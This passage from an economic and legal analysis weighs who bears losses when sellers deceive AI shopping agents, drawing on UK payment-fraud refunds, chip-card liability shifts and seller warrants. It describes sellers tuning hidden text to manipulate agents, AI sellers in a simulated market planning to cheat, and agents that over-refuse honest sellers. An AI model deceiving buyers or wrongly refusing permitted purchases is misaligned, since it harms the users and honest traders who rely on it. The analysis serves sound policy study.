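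In the invented example, this worry is justified only at some levels of enforcement. Users will pay $200,000 for skeptical design as long as they bear at least $250,000 of the losses, so they stop paying once sellers repay more than 37.5 percent. If a deceptive sale earns the seller $10, losing skeptical design does no harm, because a 25 percent chance of paying $40 already stops the deception. If it earns $30, sellers keep cheating until the chance reaches 75 percent, so between 37.5 and 75 percent they still cheat while users have no reason to pay for an agent that would catch them. Somewhat stronger enforcement can therefore lead to higher total losses than weak enforcement.

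The closest real test is the UK's refund rule for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the liability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated in an independent review that the policy reduced losses by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator, which commissioned the review, also reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams and says the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most.

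Customers do not seem to have become reckless. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard, the economists' term for taking less care because someone else will pay. The consumer group Which? pointed out that parts of the banking industry had predicted there would be. But firms may refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent and may deduct up to £100 from a claim, so customers could still lose money.

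Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* puts the extra costs to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year. Deducting these from the saving leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million, before subtracting any fraud that moved to channels outside the scheme. The estimate covers only the first year, and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that it misses frauds that victims take a long time to notice. The average victim of a romance scam, for example, makes 9.7 payments before realising it is a scam. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the policy began. That could mean more fraud or more complete refunds.

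For shopping agents, the UK result is mainly evidence about the developer's duty. The firms that had to pay could also inspect and block payments, so having to pay gave them a reason to check. Making only the bootmaker liable gives the developer no such reason. The claim that protecting credulous agents reduces developers' effort is therefore most convincing when sellers provide all the protection, and weak when developers pay part of the losses.

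### Whether demanding careful agents helps dishonest sellers

An expert-buyer standard helps dishonest sellers, since they keep whatever they take from any agent that doesn't meet it. A milder rule would make the seller liable only if the buyer's agent had met a reasonable standard of skepticism. This is Shavell's contributory negligence defence. It works well in his model because victims take care to keep their claims, so injurers still expect to pay and take care too.

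The model doesn't fit agents because the developer, not the user, decides how careful an agent is, and the user often can't tell. Suppose that half of the 1,000,000 purchases go through agents that fail the standard. Sellers would owe nothing for 5,000 deceptive purchases, which cost users $200,000. A seller who could recognise those agents might deceive only them. The defence would then reward sellers for deceiving users who had unknowingly picked a bad agent.

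Shavell mentions that this can be avoided if injurers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses, since both then have a full incentive to take care. A fine on a deceptive seller works this way because the seller pays but the buyer is not compensated. But it is hard on a user who could not have known that the agent was easily deceived. A developer's duty of care produces similar incentives and lets that user claim compensation from the developer.

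The case for considering the agent's care is stronger when the seller was honest. The shop that gives away a waterproofing spray should not have to compensate a user whose agent took this to mean that the boots were waterproof, because the agent's developer could fix that mistake more cheaply than the shop could.

### Competition and the quality users cannot see

If users want skeptical agents, competition might produce them without any new law. Shavell's model shows that this depends on whether buyers can observe how risky each firm's product is. If they can, firms take the right amount of care even without liability, because buyers pay less for risky products. But if buyers know only the average risk, no firm can charge more for being careful, so no firm takes care.

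Agents are closer to the second case. In the invented example, a user who makes 50 purchases a year encounters deception about once every two years, far too rarely to compare agents. After some tricks, such as the hidden text, the user never learns about it. *Consumer Overdose and Why Consumer Protection is Good For Competition* describes the same problem with sellers. If buyers cannot tell honest traders from fraudsters, their best response is to stay away. Honest traders then have little reason to remain honest, and possibly only the fraudsters survive.

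In experiments by Li and colleagues, newer models resisted sales techniques much better than older ones, although no law required this. Developers compete to make models more capable, and some skepticism seems to come with greater capability. It is less certain that they will pay for checks that only help against dishonest sellers and slow the agent down, especially in cheap agents.

Developers who earn money from sellers have even less reason to block deceptive purchases. Suppose a developer receives a $3 commission on each sale. Blocking 8,000 deceptive purchases would cost it $24,000, unless the users bought something else through the agent. Busch notes that an agent's decision process is harder to inspect than a search ranking, for which some transparency rules already exist. Busch suggests that providers may need a duty of "loyalty by design". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai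 and Riedl, 2026) finds that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks the duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest that bind human agents, and calls for developers to train models to follow them.

Harm can arise without anyone planning it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform that controls how products appear and sellers who write the listings, each learning by trial and error what earns the most. The platform puts high bidders in prominent positions, which agents tend to favour, and sellers learn to write listings that appeal to the same biases. Both profit from the agents' mistakes without communicating, and the platform doesn't have to understand why its ranking makes money. Intent to deceive would be hard to prove in such a market, which is one advantage of the usual rule that deception does not require intent.

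### The race between tricks and checks

So far, the example has treated the seller's tricks as fixed, but a seller can run a popular agent on its own page repeatedly until some wording works. Suppose sellers spend $100,000 on new tricks, and these reduce the share of losses that skeptical design prevents from 80 to 40 percent. The design now saves $160,000 and still costs $200,000. The developer must either improve the design or give it up, and improving it gives sellers a reason to spend again. Much of what each side spends only cancels out the other's spending.

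If skeptical design succeeds in reducing deception, developers may also lose their reason to keep it. It pays for itself only while at least 0.625 percent of purchases involve deception. At that rate, a million purchases include 6,250 losses of $40, and preventing 80 percent of them saves $200,000, which is what the checks cost. If the rate fell lower, developers could save money by dropping the checks, and deception would become attractive to sellers again. Cheating would therefore probably rise and fall without disappearing. A developer's duty of care does not remove this problem, since a court applying Hand's formula would excuse the developer whenever the checks cost more than they saved. Seller liability, by contrast, makes deception itself more expensive, which is a good reason to keep sellers liable even when developers are liable too.

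Blocking one kind of fraud can push fraudsters toward another, as happened with payment cards. In the UK, chip-and-PIN cards made counterfeit and stolen cards harder to use in shops. King (2019), in *Future of US Fraud in Post EMV Environment*, reports that losses on UK cards were nevertheless 55 percent higher in 2017 than in 2010, at £566.0 million. Of this, £409.4 million, or 72 percent, came from purchases made without the physical card, such as those online. King thinks fraudsters moved to these purchases because the chip didn't protect them, but also notes that such purchases were growing fast, so the figures overstate how much fraud moved because of the chip. Sellers who can no longer get hidden text past an agent may similarly start buying reviews, which are harder to detect than hidden text and also fool people.

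The race also hurts honest sellers. An agent built to distrust every seller will look for signs of reliability, such as thousands of reviews or a famous brand, and a new bootmaker has neither. In the example, wrongly refused purchases cost users only $50,000. If users lose $5 of value on each one, the agent refuses 10,000 good purchases, or about 1 percent of the total. But if all of those purchases were from small shops that would otherwise make 50,000 sales through this agent, the shops lose a fifth of those sales. Most of the lost sales probably go to larger competitors.

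A duty on developers could make agents wrongly refuse even more honest sellers. Shavell explains that people take too much care when courts may misjudge how careful they were. A developer that has to pay when its agent buys from a fake shop, but not when it refuses an honest one, will make the agent refuse too often. Payment firms in the UK had a similar incentive. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger fraud controls seem to have caused more friction in some payments, but it found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. Users may notice a delayed bank transfer more readily than a product their agent never mentioned, so developers could get away with more false alarms than banks. Courts and testers should count wrongful refusals as failures too.

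### Certification, safe harbours and other tools

Certification addresses the problem that users can't see an agent's quality. An independent laboratory would run each agent through honest and dishonest shops and award a label to the agents that did well. The test should measure what an agent buys rather than how much work it does, because in Li and colleagues' experiments, written advice slowed an agent almost as much as the checking software did but helped it much less. The laboratory would have to keep some of the shops' tricks secret so that developers couldn't train for them, and repeat the test whenever a model changed. The laboratory should not depend on developers for its income, or it would have the same conflict of interest as an agent paid by sellers.

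A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. US card networks introduced a similar rule in October 2015. As the Kansas City Fed explains, losses from fraud in shops moved from the card issuer to the merchant if the issuer's card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal to read it. If both or neither had adopted chips, the issuer remained liable. A merchant could therefore avoid the loss by installing a terminal, and the use of chips increased significantly.

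Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, examined data from merchant processors and debit networks and concluded that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the rule took effect. The rule clearly shifted losses to merchants, but the study is weaker evidence of how much fraud it prevented, because it covers only the first few years, takes its overall fraud rates from other studies and has no comparable group of merchants outside the rule.

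An agent that was skeptical in March may be easy to fool by December, whereas a card terminal's ability to read chips doesn't change in this way. A safe harbour for developers would therefore need an expiry date, and should cover only the version that passed the test. In the invented example, it would spare a developer with the skeptical design from lawsuits over the remaining $80,000 of losses. It should not protect the seller. The card rule could also be a model for dividing losses between companies. The developer could bear the loss if its agent ignored verified product data offered by the marketplace, and the marketplace could bear it if it offered no such data.

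Publishing test results is cheaper and needs no pass mark. The UK regulator began publishing figures on each firm's fraud and refunds in October 2023, a year before refunds became compulsory. The two policies overlap, so it is hard to know how much of the later improvement came from publication. For agents, a published table would also show dishonest sellers which ones are easiest to deceive. Publishing overall scores but withholding the tricks that worked would reduce that risk.

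Insurers could use test results to set premiums. In Shavell's model, liability insurance preserves a company's incentive to take care if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. Suppose that, under the developer's duty, a policy covered all the losses that users did not recover from sellers. A fair premium would be $360,000 for the ordinary agent and $72,000 for the skeptical one. The $288,000 difference is more than the skeptical design costs. An insurer that could not tell the two agents apart would have to leave the developer with part of the risk. Insurers might also be reluctant to cover a popular agent at all, since one new trick could affect all of its users in the same week.

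Other tools target the seller. Busch suggests building consumer protection into the protocols that agents use to buy, so that compliance becomes largely automatic. A protocol could reject any listing for waterproof boots that didn't state how long the waterproofing lasts. The seller would then have to put the twenty-hour limit in the listing instead of the small print, but the protocol could not verify the number. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) focuses on the marketplace, which can set reputation penalties for dishonest AI traders without changing the models.

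In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a way for sellers to back their claims with money. In their simulated market, AI sellers know whether a product is of high or low quality, and AI buyers find out only after paying. Selling a good product honestly earns $4, and passing off a bad one as good earns $6. With ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating no longer matters. The researchers let sellers attach a "warrant" to a listing by depositing $8. A buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and receives the deposit if the claim was false, which turns the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Lying with a warrant therefore earns less on average than selling a good product honestly if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

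Warrants reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and the benefit to buyers nearly doubled. These results come from five runs with GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, in a market where the platform fixed all prices. When the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, warrants no longer clearly reduced cheating.

A deposit works well for the leaky boot, because the user can discover the leak and prove it. It could also help an honest new bootmaker, who has no reviews but can back the word "waterproof" with money, although a small shop may struggle to tie up cash on every pair. A deposit does much less to deter hidden text that sells a sound boot, because the buyer has no false claim to challenge and the seller gets the deposit back.
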